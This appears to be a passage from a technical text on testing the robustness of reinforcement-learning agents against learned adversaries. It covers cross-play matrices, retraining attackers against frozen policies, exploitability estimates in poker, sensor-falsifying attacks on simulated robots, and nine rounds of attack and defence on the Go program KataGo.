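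Each matrix also gives lower bounds on the gaps defined at the start. The bound on P4's adversary gap is P4's return against A4 minus the lowest return in P4's row. In the forgetting example, this is 50 − 25 = 25, so A4 is at least 25 points short of a best response to P4. The bound on the protagonist gap is the highest return in A4's column minus P4's return against A4, which is 80 − 50 = 30 in the cycling example.

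Both bounds are zero for the latest pair in the progress example, but the gaps may be much larger because the matrix contains only attacks that the run has found. If an adversary has been stuck at a return of 60 and has never tried the attack that would lower it to 20, the late entries will all be 60. A block of identical numbers therefore fits several explanations of a plateau listed in the previous section.

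Small differences between average returns can be noise. If the return of a single attempt has a standard deviation of 20, an average over five attempts has a standard error of about 9, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 13. The steps of 10 in the first table would be hard to detect with only five attempts per pairing. Using the same starting conditions for every pairing helps if those conditions cause much of the variation.

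### Two turbines and three training schemes

Quick and colleagues built matrices of this kind for their wind turbines in 2026, and the results depended heavily on which opponents they included. Their simulation has two Vestas V80 turbines, seven rotor diameters apart, in a wind of 6 to 7 metres per second that blows almost along the line between them. The front turbine's wake of slower air reduces the rear turbine's output. The protagonist can turn the turbines slightly away from the wind to steer the wake aside. Its reward is the gain in total power over a baseline in which both turbines face the wind.

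The comparison covered the three training schemes described at the start, all with PPO and 250,000 steps per iteration. Arms Race uses only the latest adversary, Synthetic Self Play draws on all the earlier adversaries and adds ordinary sensor noise as an option, and Self-Play trains the protagonist and adversary at the same time.

After training, every protagonist played every adversary from its own scheme in the same five test episodes, each lasting 2,000 simulated seconds. The matrices also included accurate sensors, ordinary noise and a conventional controller that uses a model of the wake to choose its settings.

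On the diagonal, the Self-Play curve flattened with the adversary ahead. The Arms Race and Synthetic Self Play curves did not settle. Quick and colleagues say Self-Play appears to have converged, but they also think that probably none of the schemes will ever converge.

Other parts of the matrices showed forgetting. Arms Race protagonists generally did worse with accurate sensors as training continued, although the paper is not entirely clear about when. In discussing the matrix, it singles out the ninth protagonist as having lost the ability to work with accurate sensors, but its summary plot shows the low point at iteration 4 and a recovery after iteration 6. Synthetic Self Play did best with accurate sensors in nearly every iteration, but lost this ability after iteration 8.

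The adversaries also showed forgetting in both Arms Race and Synthetic Self Play, where later adversaries did less damage to the conventional controller than the first ones had. This controller is useful as a fixed opponent, but it is an insensitive test because, by design, false readings can at worst reduce its output to the baseline. Tests against it therefore can't show how much further an attack might lower the output of a learned controller.

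In these tests, Self-Play produced the strongest adversaries, which did the most damage to the conventional controller and by far the most to the protagonists from their own scheme. Quick and colleagues then played the best protagonist and the best adversary from each scheme against each other, and added a protagonist trained only on ordinary noise. This time the Arms Race adversary did the most damage, and the Arms Race protagonist was the most robust. Its worst result was a gain of 7.9 per cent over the baseline, while the noise-trained protagonist's worst was a loss of 39 per cent.

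The Self-Play adversaries probably looked strong because their own protagonists were weak. Quick and colleagues tested protagonists against Self-Play adversary 6, which falsified several signals at once and made the rear turbine's power appear to be zero. The noise-trained protagonist turned the turbines so far that it would probably have broken real ones. Arms Race protagonist 7 produced 15.76 per cent more power than the baseline.

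The ranking of the schemes rests on only five test episodes per pairing, in simulated wind without turbulence. Quick and colleagues warn that other training seeds would almost certainly give different results. The schemes also collected data differently, with Self-Play using one simulated wind farm at a time and the others using six in parallel. A developer should therefore be cautious about choosing Arms Race on this evidence. The reversal is still a good reason not to judge an adversary only by the protagonists it trained with.

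### Measuring changes in behaviour

Two adversaries can have the same returns in a cross-play matrix even if their attacks are very different. To find out whether an adversary's behaviour has stopped changing, a developer can compare how its checkpoints act on a fixed set of states, preferably collected from several points in the run.

One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over the saved states:

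change = average over s of Σ_w a_new(w | s) · ln(a_new(w | s) / a_old(w | s))

Suppose an adversary can push left or right, and the old version pushes left 90 per cent of the time in a certain state. The divergence in that state is about 0.04 if the new version pushes left 80 per cent of the time, and about 0.51 if it does so 50 per cent of the time.

A simpler measure is the share of states in which the most likely action has changed. It misses the fall from 90 to 80 per cent in the probability of pushing left, because left is still the more likely push. But it counts a fall from 51 to 49 per cent as a change, even though the divergence is less than 0.001. When the adversary chooses the strength of a push as well as its direction, an easier measure to interpret is the average difference between the old and new forces, as a fraction of the attack budget.

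All these measures depend on which states the developer saves. A policy can change a lot in states that never come up in play without any effect, while a small change as a walker shifts its weight may decide whether it falls. Recording which states come up in play is therefore also useful.

Nolfi and Floreano made a similar comparison using each robot's average speed and its average distance from its opponent. They tested the best robot of each generation against the best opponents of every generation, so that all the robots faced the same opposition. On a plot of the two measures, the prey formed two clusters, one staying still and one moving fast. Both clusters contained robots from early and later generations, so the prey's return to old strategies was visible without using their scores. The predators were spread along a continuous range between chasing and waiting. Nolfi and Floreano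 chose the two measures to illustrate behaviour they had already seen, so the plot might not have shown a cycle in some other behaviour.

A summary of behaviour can also level off before learning ends. Simione and Nolfi measured the complexity of a robot's behaviour by how much its forward speed and turning speed changed from one step to the next. With their main algorithm, complexity increased until generation 90,000, but the prey kept getting better against the final predators until generation 120,000.

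The opposite mistake is to treat every change as learning. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul and colleagues studied agents that estimate the value of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. In typical settings such as Atari games, the preferred action changed in a large fraction of states within a few updates. They called this policy churn.

Churn can leave the return almost constant when several actions are about equally good. Suppose an adversary estimates that pushing left will reduce the protagonist's return by 40.1 points and pushing right will reduce it by 40.0. A tiny update can reverse that order with almost no effect on the damage, and one update to a neural network can reverse many such close rankings at once. Schaul and colleagues measured churn in agents that choose actions by estimated value, and its rate may be different for adversaries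 trained with PPO.

A developer who waits for the adversary's actions to stop changing may wait forever. A more practical test is to compare changes in its actions with changes in the cross-play matrix. If the actions keep changing but old and new adversaries do the same damage to each saved protagonist, the changes probably don't matter for those protagonists. If the damage changes as well, the adversary is still learning, forgetting or cycling.

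### Swapping adversaries between runs

Checkpoints from one run share a history, which limits what we can learn by comparing them. Miconi and Channon warn that tests within a run can show progress relative to that run's earlier policies, but not that its final policies are good in general.

Nolfi and Floreano found an example when they gave the prey a camera too. They compared training against opponents from the previous ten generations with training against a random selection from all earlier generations. The second method produced the larger improvement in its own master tournament. But when the best robots from the two methods played each other, those from the first tended to do better, although the results varied widely between runs. Training against all earlier generations had made the robots better at beating their own past opponents without making them better overall.

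*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) distinguishes progress against current opponents (local), earlier opponents (historical) and all possible opponents (global). Nobody can test against every possible opponent, so the paper suggests estimating global progress with opponents from independent runs. It compares four algorithms that use large archives of opponents or filter out changes that help only against current ones. All four made global progress in the long run on a predator-prey task, so endless cycling is avoidable at least on that task, but they differed in how fast they progressed and how much they backslid.

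A developer can train several protagonist-adversary pairs from different random seeds and then test each protagonist against every adversary. With five runs, this takes only 25 pairings. Suppose a protagonist gets a return of 60 against its own adversary but only 35 against an adversary from another run. Its own adversary has then missed an attack that would lower the return by at least 25 more points, even if its training curve is flat. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky et al., 2020) reported that protagonists trained against a single adversary were highly exploitable by new adversaries, and proposed training against a population instead.

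When the swapped adversaries do less damage than the original, the result is harder to interpret. The original may be close to a best response, or the others may have specialised in weaknesses that this protagonist doesn't have. Runs that use the same algorithm and kind of network may also all miss the same attack, in which case more seeds may not help.

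## Training a new adversary against a frozen protagonist

Adversaries from other runs learned to attack other protagonists, so they may miss a weakness that only this protagonist has. A more direct test is to freeze the protagonist and train a new adversary against it. If the new adversary lowers the protagonist's return well below what the old one did, the old one was not near a best response, even if its training curve was flat.

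### What freezing changes

Attacking a fixed protagonist is a single-agent problem, because the protagonist is part of an environment that doesn't change as the adversary learns. Any standard single-agent algorithm can therefore search for the best attack. The cycling seen in matching pennies can't occur here because it needs two learners, but the adversary can still get stuck on a poor attack, as single agents often do.

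The problem is this simple only if the state includes everything that affects the protagonist's behaviour. If the protagonist's network has a memory, its next action depends on past readings as well as the current one, so an adversary that can't see that memory has a harder problem.

Like a swap between runs, the test limits the adversary gap from one side only. A newly trained attack a′ can't do more damage than a best response, so

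J(p, a) − J(p, a′) ≤ adversary gap.

This holds even if the new adversary is far from the best attack. But if the old and new adversaries both hold the protagonist to 60, the inequality shows only that the gap is at least zero, which was already known.

### Adversarial policies

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that training a new adversary against a frozen protagonist can expose major weaknesses. The protagonists were simulated robots that other researchers had trained in pairs for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps, with each robot facing randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze one robot of each pair and trained a new opponent against it with PPO for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the original training.

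In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker from the original training won 47 per cent of games. The new blocker won 86 per cent, so the original was at least 39 percentage points short of a best response. The new blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell too, without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of its games against the new blocker, which shows that the attack worked through what the runner saw.

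One argument for training a new adversary is that it can succeed even when the original pair has reached a local equilibrium, where small changes help neither side. The new adversary starts from random parameters, probably far from the old adversary's, so it isn't stuck at the same equilibrium.

The search didn't always find a best response. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, the new adversaries won 62 and 45 per cent of games against two of the frozen robots, less than existing opponents did, whereas a best response would do at least as well as any existing opponent. Gleave and colleagues found even lower win rates with four-legged robots and suggest that an adversary with fewer joints to pose has less scope to confuse its victim. That is plausible, but a weak search would also produce low win rates.

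Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate from about 87 per cent to about 10 per cent. But another new adversary then beat the retrained runner at least as often as before, this time by tripping it. The result of a frozen-protagonist test therefore applies only to the version of the protagonist tested. Repeated attacks on Go programs have since confirmed this limitation.

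### Checking learned attacks against exact answers

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used the same idea to estimate exploitability. They replaced the exact best response in its definition with one learned through tree search and a neural network. In small games, they could also compute exploitability exactly and see how much the learned attack had missed.

The table gives the sum of the gaps when the frozen policy plays both sides. Leduc is a simplified poker game, Liar's Dice is a bluffing game, and A2C is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The last two rows come from a version of heads-up poker with about 4 × 10¹³ distinguishable situations, where the frozen policies are simple enough to analyse exactly.

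| Game and frozen policy | Exact sum of gaps | Found by the learned attack | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, random play | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice, trained with A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Leduc, random play | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc, trained with A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Heads-up poker, always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |
| Heads-up poker, random play | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |

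Much of the error in Leduc poker came from the neural network. When Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a table of values, the attack on random play reached 4.72 out of a possible 4.74.

The worst result was against a simple player that always calls. An older method found 99 per cent of that gap because it uses a hand-written poker rule that assumes the opponent will call. Against random play, the older method found only 65 per cent of the gap, while the learned attack found 99 per cent. A tester who had used either method alone would have badly underestimated one of the two gaps.

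These checks are encouraging, but the frozen policies were weak. Both A2C agents were easier to exploit than random play. The share found could be much lower against a strong protagonist, whose remaining weaknesses are rarer.

In chess, Timbers and colleagues attacked successive versions of an agent modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The attack beat a version saved after 50,000 training updates but not those saved after 100,000 or more. The stronger settings of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, still beat the later agent. Timbers and colleagues believe their attacker never won a game by chance and so had no reward to learn from. They suggest starting the attacker from a network trained on the agent's own games.

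A strong opponent also can't replace a learned attack. Against the A2C agent in Leduc, a near-equilibrium strategy won only about 30 per cent of what a best response would have won. Equilibrium play protects a player against every opponent, but it isn't tailored to exploit the mistakes of a particular one.

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released code that computes exact exploitability for five games much larger than Leduc. These games have about 6 million to 27 million information states (situations that a player can tell apart), compared with 936 in Leduc. Given a frozen policy, the code calculates the value of every action against it and chooses the best action in each information state, which takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. Rudolph and colleagues used it to compare training algorithms over 7,000 runs. Researchers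 could use the same action values to grade learned attacks in these games.

Another option is to calibrate a learned attack on a small game and then use it on a larger one. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) does this with simulated takeover auctions. In an auction too large for exact methods, the calibrated attack found no weakness in PPO-trained policies above the smallest size it could detect. Naboulsi still calls the result "a lower bound, not a Nash certificate", rightly, because the calibration may not carry over to the larger auction.

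### A protocol for the test

A developer can run the test as follows:

1. Freeze the exact policy that will be deployed.
2. Measure its return under the jointly trained adversary.
3. Continue training that adversary against the frozen protagonist.
4. Train fresh adversaries under the same attack budget, from several random starts and with different settings and algorithms.
5. Pick the strongest adversary from steps 3 and 4, then test it and the original on new episodes.
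6. Report the difference in return, its uncertainty, the settings tried and the compute spent.

The choice in step 1 matters because different versions from one run can have very different weaknesses, so testing a policy averaged over training reveals little about a product that uses the last policy. In one of the auctions that Naboulsi could solve exactly, the last policy from PPO training had an exploitability of 0.052, while the average policy over the second half of training had an exploitability of 0.021.

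Steps 3 and 4 test for different problems. If the old adversary improves as soon as the protagonist is frozen, it had not finished learning. If the protagonist's return stays at 60 against the old adversary while fresh ones lower it to 35, the old adversary was probably stuck. Continuing the old adversary also helps where fresh ones earn no reward, as in chess, because it can already do some damage. The developer should restore its learning rate if that had decayed, and reward it only for lowering the protagonist's return. Otherwise, an adversary trained with an entropy bonus or a penalty for causing falls would keep optimising the wrong quantity. *NashDreamer* (2026) makes this change to the reward in its best-response test, removing the penalty and the exploration bonus that its comparison algorithm uses in ordinary training.

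Variety in step 4 can come from random starts or different algorithms. *NashDreamer* trains ten PPO attackers and reports the strongest, because an average would give a looser bound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three attackers by different methods, including one that looks only one step ahead, and also keeps the best. Three methods may be more informative than ten copies of one, since copies are more likely to miss the same weaknesses.

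*NashDreamer* adds a useful check for failed searches. The best response must do at least as well as the opponent already in the evaluated pair. If it doesn't, the paper marks the result as a failed search rather than evidence of robustness. The same check would have flagged the two sumo results above. But matching the old adversary doesn't show that no better one exists.

Step 5 uses new episodes because picking the lowest of many noisy scores exaggerates the damage. Suppose the protagonist's true average return is 60 against each of 2,000 attackers, and each measured average has a standard error of 2. The lowest score will typically be about 53 by luck. The developer would report a gap of 7 that doesn't exist, so the "lower bound" would be false. Retesting the selected attacker on new episodes removes this bias.

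If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20 and each adversary gets 1,000 new episodes, the difference between the two average returns has a standard error of about 0.9. If the measured average falls from 60 to 35, the gap is at least 25, give or take about 2. This margin covers only measurement noise. To make a claim about the training method, the developer would have to repeat the whole test on protagonists from several training runs.

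Repeating the test on successive checkpoints shows whether the protagonist is getting harder to attack. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this for an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In a three-player version, a new opponent trained against frozen copies of the agent earned less against more advanced checkpoints, with its reward falling to about 0.25 units per round. The agent may have become more robust, or its weaknesses may have become too hard for a small network to find. Exact values would distinguish between these explanations, and a stronger search would partly do so.

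### An evaluation with 2,328 attackers per agent

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, ran this kind of test on an unusually large scale. They considered 2,328 learned attackers for each frozen agent, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200. The attackers came from 776 different settings with three random seeds each. All of them falsify the agent's sensor readings, and they are of three kinds:

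- SA-RL trains a policy that chooses the false readings directly. This is the learned attack that Zhang, Chen and colleagues used on Ant.
- PA-AD trains a policy that chooses a harmful action, then looks for false readings that will make the agent take it.
- Robust SARSA learns to estimate the agent's future return and uses the estimate to find damaging readings.

Two of the six training methods in the comparison alternate between training the agent and training the adversary. SA-ATLA trains the agent against an SA-RL adversary, and PA-ATLA trains it against a PA-AD adversary. The PA-AD adversary's search is often easier, because a robot usually has fewer motors than sensor readings. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 6 motors and 17 readings.

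The other methods have no learned adversary. SA-Reg penalises an agent whose actions change a lot under permitted sensor errors, and Radial trains on a pessimistic version of the usual loss. Advis, the method that Andam and colleagues propose, estimates the return under attack from ordinary experience. It does so by giving more weight to actions that an attack would make more likely. The table leaves out the sixth method, WocaR-RL, whose HalfCheetah agent fell from 5,666 to −89. Each entry gives the return without an attack, then the return under the strongest attacker found:

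| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

The SA-ATLA agent lost about 94 per cent of its return on HalfCheetah, and the strongest attacker was an SA-RL policy, the same kind of adversary the agent had trained against. The training adversary may never have found so damaging an attack, or it may have found one that the agent never learned to resist. The agent's return under its own final training adversary would help show which happened, but the results table doesn't include it. The adversary gap would also be measured from that return, so the fall of 5,058 points measures only the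 damage from attack.

A new attacker also has an easier problem than the adversary in the training run. It trains for up to 2 million steps against one fixed agent, while SA-ATLA's adversary trains against an agent that keeps changing. Even well-run joint training might therefore leave some gap at the end.

The results for PA-ATLA on Walker2d show why testing against one kind of attacker isn't enough. The best of 600 SA-RL attackers lowered the return to 4,701, the best of 1,296 PA-AD attackers lowered it to 3,737, and Robust SARSA lowered it to 1,624. A developer who had trained only the 600 SA-RL attackers would have had good reason to trust the result, but would have overestimated the worst-case return by more than 3,000 points.

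Settings also matter within each kind of attack. Andam and colleagues ran PA-AD with 432 different settings, which varied learning rates and similar choices, against each of the six defences. They listed the strongest 5 per cent for each defence, about 22 settings, and compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 22 with 4 settings in common would score 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so the settings that work best against one defence are mostly not the best against another. A developer who tunes an attack on an old protagonist and reuses it on a new one may therefore conclude that the new protagonist is robust when the attack is only badly tuned.

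Andam and colleagues also argue against averaging over attackers. In one comparison of five agents, an agent that failed catastrophically under a few attacks scored better on both the mean and the median than one that never failed catastrophically. An average also depends on how many ineffective attackers the tester includes. If one of ten attackers lowers the return to 20 and the others leave it at 100, the mean is 92. Adding ten more ineffective attackers raises the mean to 96, although the protagonist is no more robust than before.

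The minimum doesn't have this problem, and it is used to define the adversary gap. Andam and colleagues report it alongside conditional value at risk, the agent's average return against the strongest few per cent of attackers. This average is less sensitive to a single lucky score, and it can change the ranking. On Walker2d, Advis did better than SA-Reg when the average covered the strongest 2 per cent of attackers or fewer, but SA-Reg did better when it covered more. Adding useless attackers still improves this average, so it is comparable only between agents that faced the same attackers.

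Averaging over episodes can also hide failures. Andam and colleagues summarise each attack by the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the returns. An attack that makes the robot fall in one in five episodes might barely change the interquartile mean, although it would lower the ordinary mean.

The comparison between methods needs more caution than the lessons about testing. Andam and colleagues proposed one of the methods and reimplemented all the others. They chose each method's final settings using the same attackers used in the results, so the scores may overstate performance against other attackers. On HalfCheetah, Advis leads Radial by only 83 points, while returns under the strongest attacks varied by more than 500 from episode to episode.

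The agents were also small, with two layers of 64 units, and trained for only 2 million steps. The attack budget rose gradually and reached full strength three-quarters of the way through, so the agents trained against full-strength attacks for about half a million steps. Andam and colleagues also tested each defence alone, while earlier work often combined SA-ATLA with a penalty like SA-Reg's. Larger agents with longer training might be more robust. These results are strong evidence that alternating training can leave serious weaknesses, but they don't show how serious those weaknesses would be in a well-resourced system.

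### When to stop searching

A stronger search might always find a worse attack, so this test has no definite end, and training more adversaries can't prove that no worse attack exists. The Walker2d results show that this is a practical concern.

The developer can instead make a claim about a stated amount of effort, such as "The strongest of 2,328 attackers, each trained for at most 2 million steps, lowered Advis to 4,111 on HalfCheetah." Others can check this claim, and it stays true if someone later finds a stronger attack. The broader claim that no attack lowers Advis below 4,111 is unproven. The limited claim is also often what a developer needs, since real attackers have limited resources too. Timbers and colleagues similarly suggest that the amount of training needed to find an exploit is itself a measure of an agent's strength. In Go, their attacker took much longer to find an exploit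 when the agent searched more before each move.

A weakness of this kind of claim is that it only covers attackers who start from nothing. Once one person has found an attack, others can copy it with almost no effort, so the relevant budget for a widely used system is that of the best-funded attacker who might publish an attack.

To help decide whether to continue, a developer can plot the lowest return found so far against the compute spent. Andam and colleagues compared random samples of 7, 14, 28 and 56 Robust SARSA settings with their full grid. The larger samples came closer to the grid's strongest attack, but none found a stronger one. If doubling the number of settings no longer lowers the return, more settings of the same kind probably won't help, and the developer should try a different kind of attack.

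The computation needed to train an adversary varies widely. The evaluation by Andam and colleagues took about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment for six agents, or roughly 36 minutes per attacker. Gleave and colleagues needed about 8 hours on four processor cores for each adversary. For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's TPUs for a day. In Leduc poker, their learned attack took 150 seconds, while an exact calculation takes 30 microseconds, so there is no reason to train an attacker when the exact answer is available.

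A flat result can also come from a bug in the code. Andam and colleagues found one in a widely reused program that searches for the sensor error with the greatest effect on an agent's actions. The search starts at the true reading, where the gradient is exactly zero, so it needs random noise to move. The bug made that noise far too small early in training, and the search barely left its starting point. Running the same code on a protagonist with a known weakness would be an easy way to catch such errors.

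Certified bounds approach the problem from the other side, by proving that no permitted attack can do more than a certain amount of damage. For false sensor readings, Andam and colleagues cite a bound of the form

largest loss of return ≤ α × D,

where α doesn't depend on the policy. D is the largest change in the agent's action probabilities that any permitted false reading can cause in any state, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1.

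This bound is usually loose. In a task with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100. At each step, an attack changes the agent's action with probability at most D, and one changed action can reduce the remaining return by at most 100. Summed over all the discounted steps, the maximum loss is 100 × 100 × D, or 10,000D. No loss can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below 0.01. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 would require D to be at most 0.001 in every state, including states that the agent never visits. SA-Reg penalises a similar quantity on a sample of states, which is useful for training but doesn't guarantee a maximum loss.

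A sufficiently tight certificate complements retraining by putting a useful upper bound on the adversary gap. Suppose the jointly trained adversary holds the protagonist to a return of 60, the best new adversary reduces it to 35, and a certificate proves that no permitted attack can push it below 10. The adversary gap is then between 25 and 50. More searching can raise the lower bound, and a better proof can reduce the upper one. In the linear control problems discussed earlier, the equations give the best attack exactly, so the two bounds are equal. For neural networks on complex tasks, they are usually far apart, and often the only upper bound is the trivial one set by the lowest possible return.

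## Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Go has far too many positions to compute an exact best response or a useful certificate, so researchers rely on trained attacks. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) alternated attack and defence for nine rounds and recorded why they stopped most rounds. Their records show that an adversary can stop improving even when a much better attack exists.

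### A blind spot in KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. As in other competitive games, the rules define the attack budget. The return is the protagonist's win rate, so the adversary gap is in percentage points.

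KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, was the strongest open-source Go program when these studies began. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores the moves that might follow. Researchers measure the amount of search per move in visits. At one visit, KataGo relies on the network's initial output. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a version from December 2023 was already superhuman at 64 visits.

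In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze KataGo and trained adversaries against it, starting from random parameters. An adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but couldn't read its weights. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick by hand and trained again.

The second adversary found the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits. The adversary loses to human amateurs, who can defend by capturing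 the small group inside the ring first.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions where this attack was under way to start 0.08 per cent of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on one Nvidia V100 processor). The retrained adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

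Later defences followed the same pattern. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two newer adversaries to KataGo's training. One of these adversaries' win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days, and it won 75 per cent of its games against the updated network at the same number of visits.

### How the nine rounds worked

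Tseng and colleagues wanted to find out whether repeated attack and defence could exhaust the supply of attacks. They started with a 2022 version of KataGo as the protagonist and Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary. Each round had four steps:

1. Freeze the adversary and train the protagonist, with 18 per cent of games against that adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill.
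2. Stop when the protagonist's win rate against the adversary plateaus, and choose a checkpoint from a stable stretch with a high win rate.
3. Freeze the protagonist and train the adversary against it, raising the protagonist's visits whenever the adversary wins often enough, usually 75 per cent of games.
4. Stop when the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it reaches its compute limit.

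Tseng and colleagues say they applied no consistent rule in step 4. The table gives the details:

| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against | Why the attack training ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | High visits made games slow to generate |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | High visits made games slow to generate |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | The adversary won 75% of training games at 256 visits |
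| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | Progress was slow |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | Progress was too slow for the budget |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | Limit of about 250 million training steps |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | Planned limit of 200 million steps, extended to 372 million |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | Limit of about 250 million training steps |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | Longer final run, with no defence to follow |

### What the stopping rules measured

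The protagonist's stopping rule measures progress against one frozen adversary. In round 1, the protagonist's win rate levelled off after 14 of the 61 GPU-days. In round 9, it stayed near 97 per cent at 300 visits for the whole block. These curves show that the protagonist had learned to handle the attack it trained against, but they don't show how it would do against attacks the adversary hadn't found.

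The adversary's rule doesn't test for a best response either. An adversary that wins 75 per cent of games at 256 visits has found an attack that works, but a better attack might win 95 per cent. Reaching the compute limit is even weaker evidence of a best response. In round 7, the win rate began climbing noticeably faster after 190 million steps, just before the planned stop at 200 million, so the researchers continued training. If the change had come slightly later, they would have missed it. Wang and colleagues' original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts.

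A successful defence block necessarily ends with a large adversary gap. When two copies of the same program play each other and swap colours between games, each wins half on average, so a best response must win at least half its games, provided the attack budget allows it to play as well as a copy would. An adversary that wins only 3 per cent is therefore at least 47 percentage points short of a best response.

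Training new adversaries was still worthwhile, because a copy of KataGo takes a lot of compute to produce and reveals little about specific blunders. Like Timbers and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues use the compute needed for a successful attack as a measure of the protagonist's robustness.

### The final protagonist under attack

After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues played every adversary against every protagonist at several search levels. The cross-play matrix looks much like the earlier progress example. With at least 16 visits, each protagonist typically beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. Adversaries also did well against earlier protagonists. Neither side showed the cycling or forgetting seen in the wind turbine experiments.

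The protagonist could probably still defend against old attacks because its training data included games from every earlier round, though the researchers hadn't planned this. Each round's games were removed from the adversary's training data during the next round, so its success against old protagonists suggests that newer attacks also work on them.

The final protagonist beat all the adversaries from rounds 1 to 8, but it was still vulnerable to a ninth. That adversary had trained against opponents using at most 512 visits per move, yet it won 59 per cent of games when the protagonist used 4,096 visits and 42 per cent when it used 65,536. A copy of the protagonist with equal search would have won half its games, but the adversary used only 600 visits per move, less than a hundredth of the protagonist's 65,536. It won with a variation on the cyclic attack, which amateurs can easily stop.

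The defence did help, since Wang and colleagues' adversary had won 97 per cent of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits after much less training. But it also made the protagonist somewhat weaker in ordinary play. When both programs used 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66 per cent of games against the final protagonist.

Tseng and colleagues then trained two new adversaries without using the protagonists from rounds 1 to 8. The first started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. It discovered a cyclic attack and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, using less than 5 per cent of the protagonist's total training compute. It then levelled off, winning only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. The second started from the finished cyclic adversary and won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096.

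The ninth adversary won 59 per cent at 4,096 visits with the same amount of search, so both new adversaries were at least 54 points short of a best response. A developer who had run only the tests of the two new adversaries would have seen two different attacks level off at almost the same low win rate, and could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the protagonist was fairly safe at 4,096 visits.

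Tseng and colleagues couldn't explain with confidence why some attacks worked at high visits and others didn't. The ninth adversary had more training and started from an adversary that already worked against a strong opponent. But the second new adversary had a similar starting point and failed at high visits. The adversary that beat KataGo's May 2024 network succeeded after also starting from a late checkpoint and training on a similar schedule. The difference may be due to chance in which attack each adversary found first.

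### Rounds 5, 6 and 8

The protagonists from rounds 5, 6 and 8 looked unusually robust because their own adversaries did badly once the protagonist had 16 or more visits. A developer choosing the protagonist with the best record against its own adversary might well have picked one of these three.

Tseng and colleagues think the problem lay with the three adversaries. The ninth adversary beat all three protagonists, even at 4,096 visits, so strong attacks on them did exist. The researchers suggest that the three adversaries got stuck in local minima, refining the first attack that had some success.

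There is strong evidence that these protagonists were vulnerable, but it is less certain why the adversaries failed. Adversaries 6 and 8 trained for only about 300 GPU-days each. Wang and colleagues' original adversary plateaued for about that long before its breakthrough, so training for these two may have ended too early. There is a stronger case that adversary 5 was stuck, because it trained for 862 GPU-days and never got past 32 visits. Attacks on these protagonists may also have been harder to find, which Tseng and colleagues don't rule out. The retraining protocol described earlier would have helped separate these explanations.

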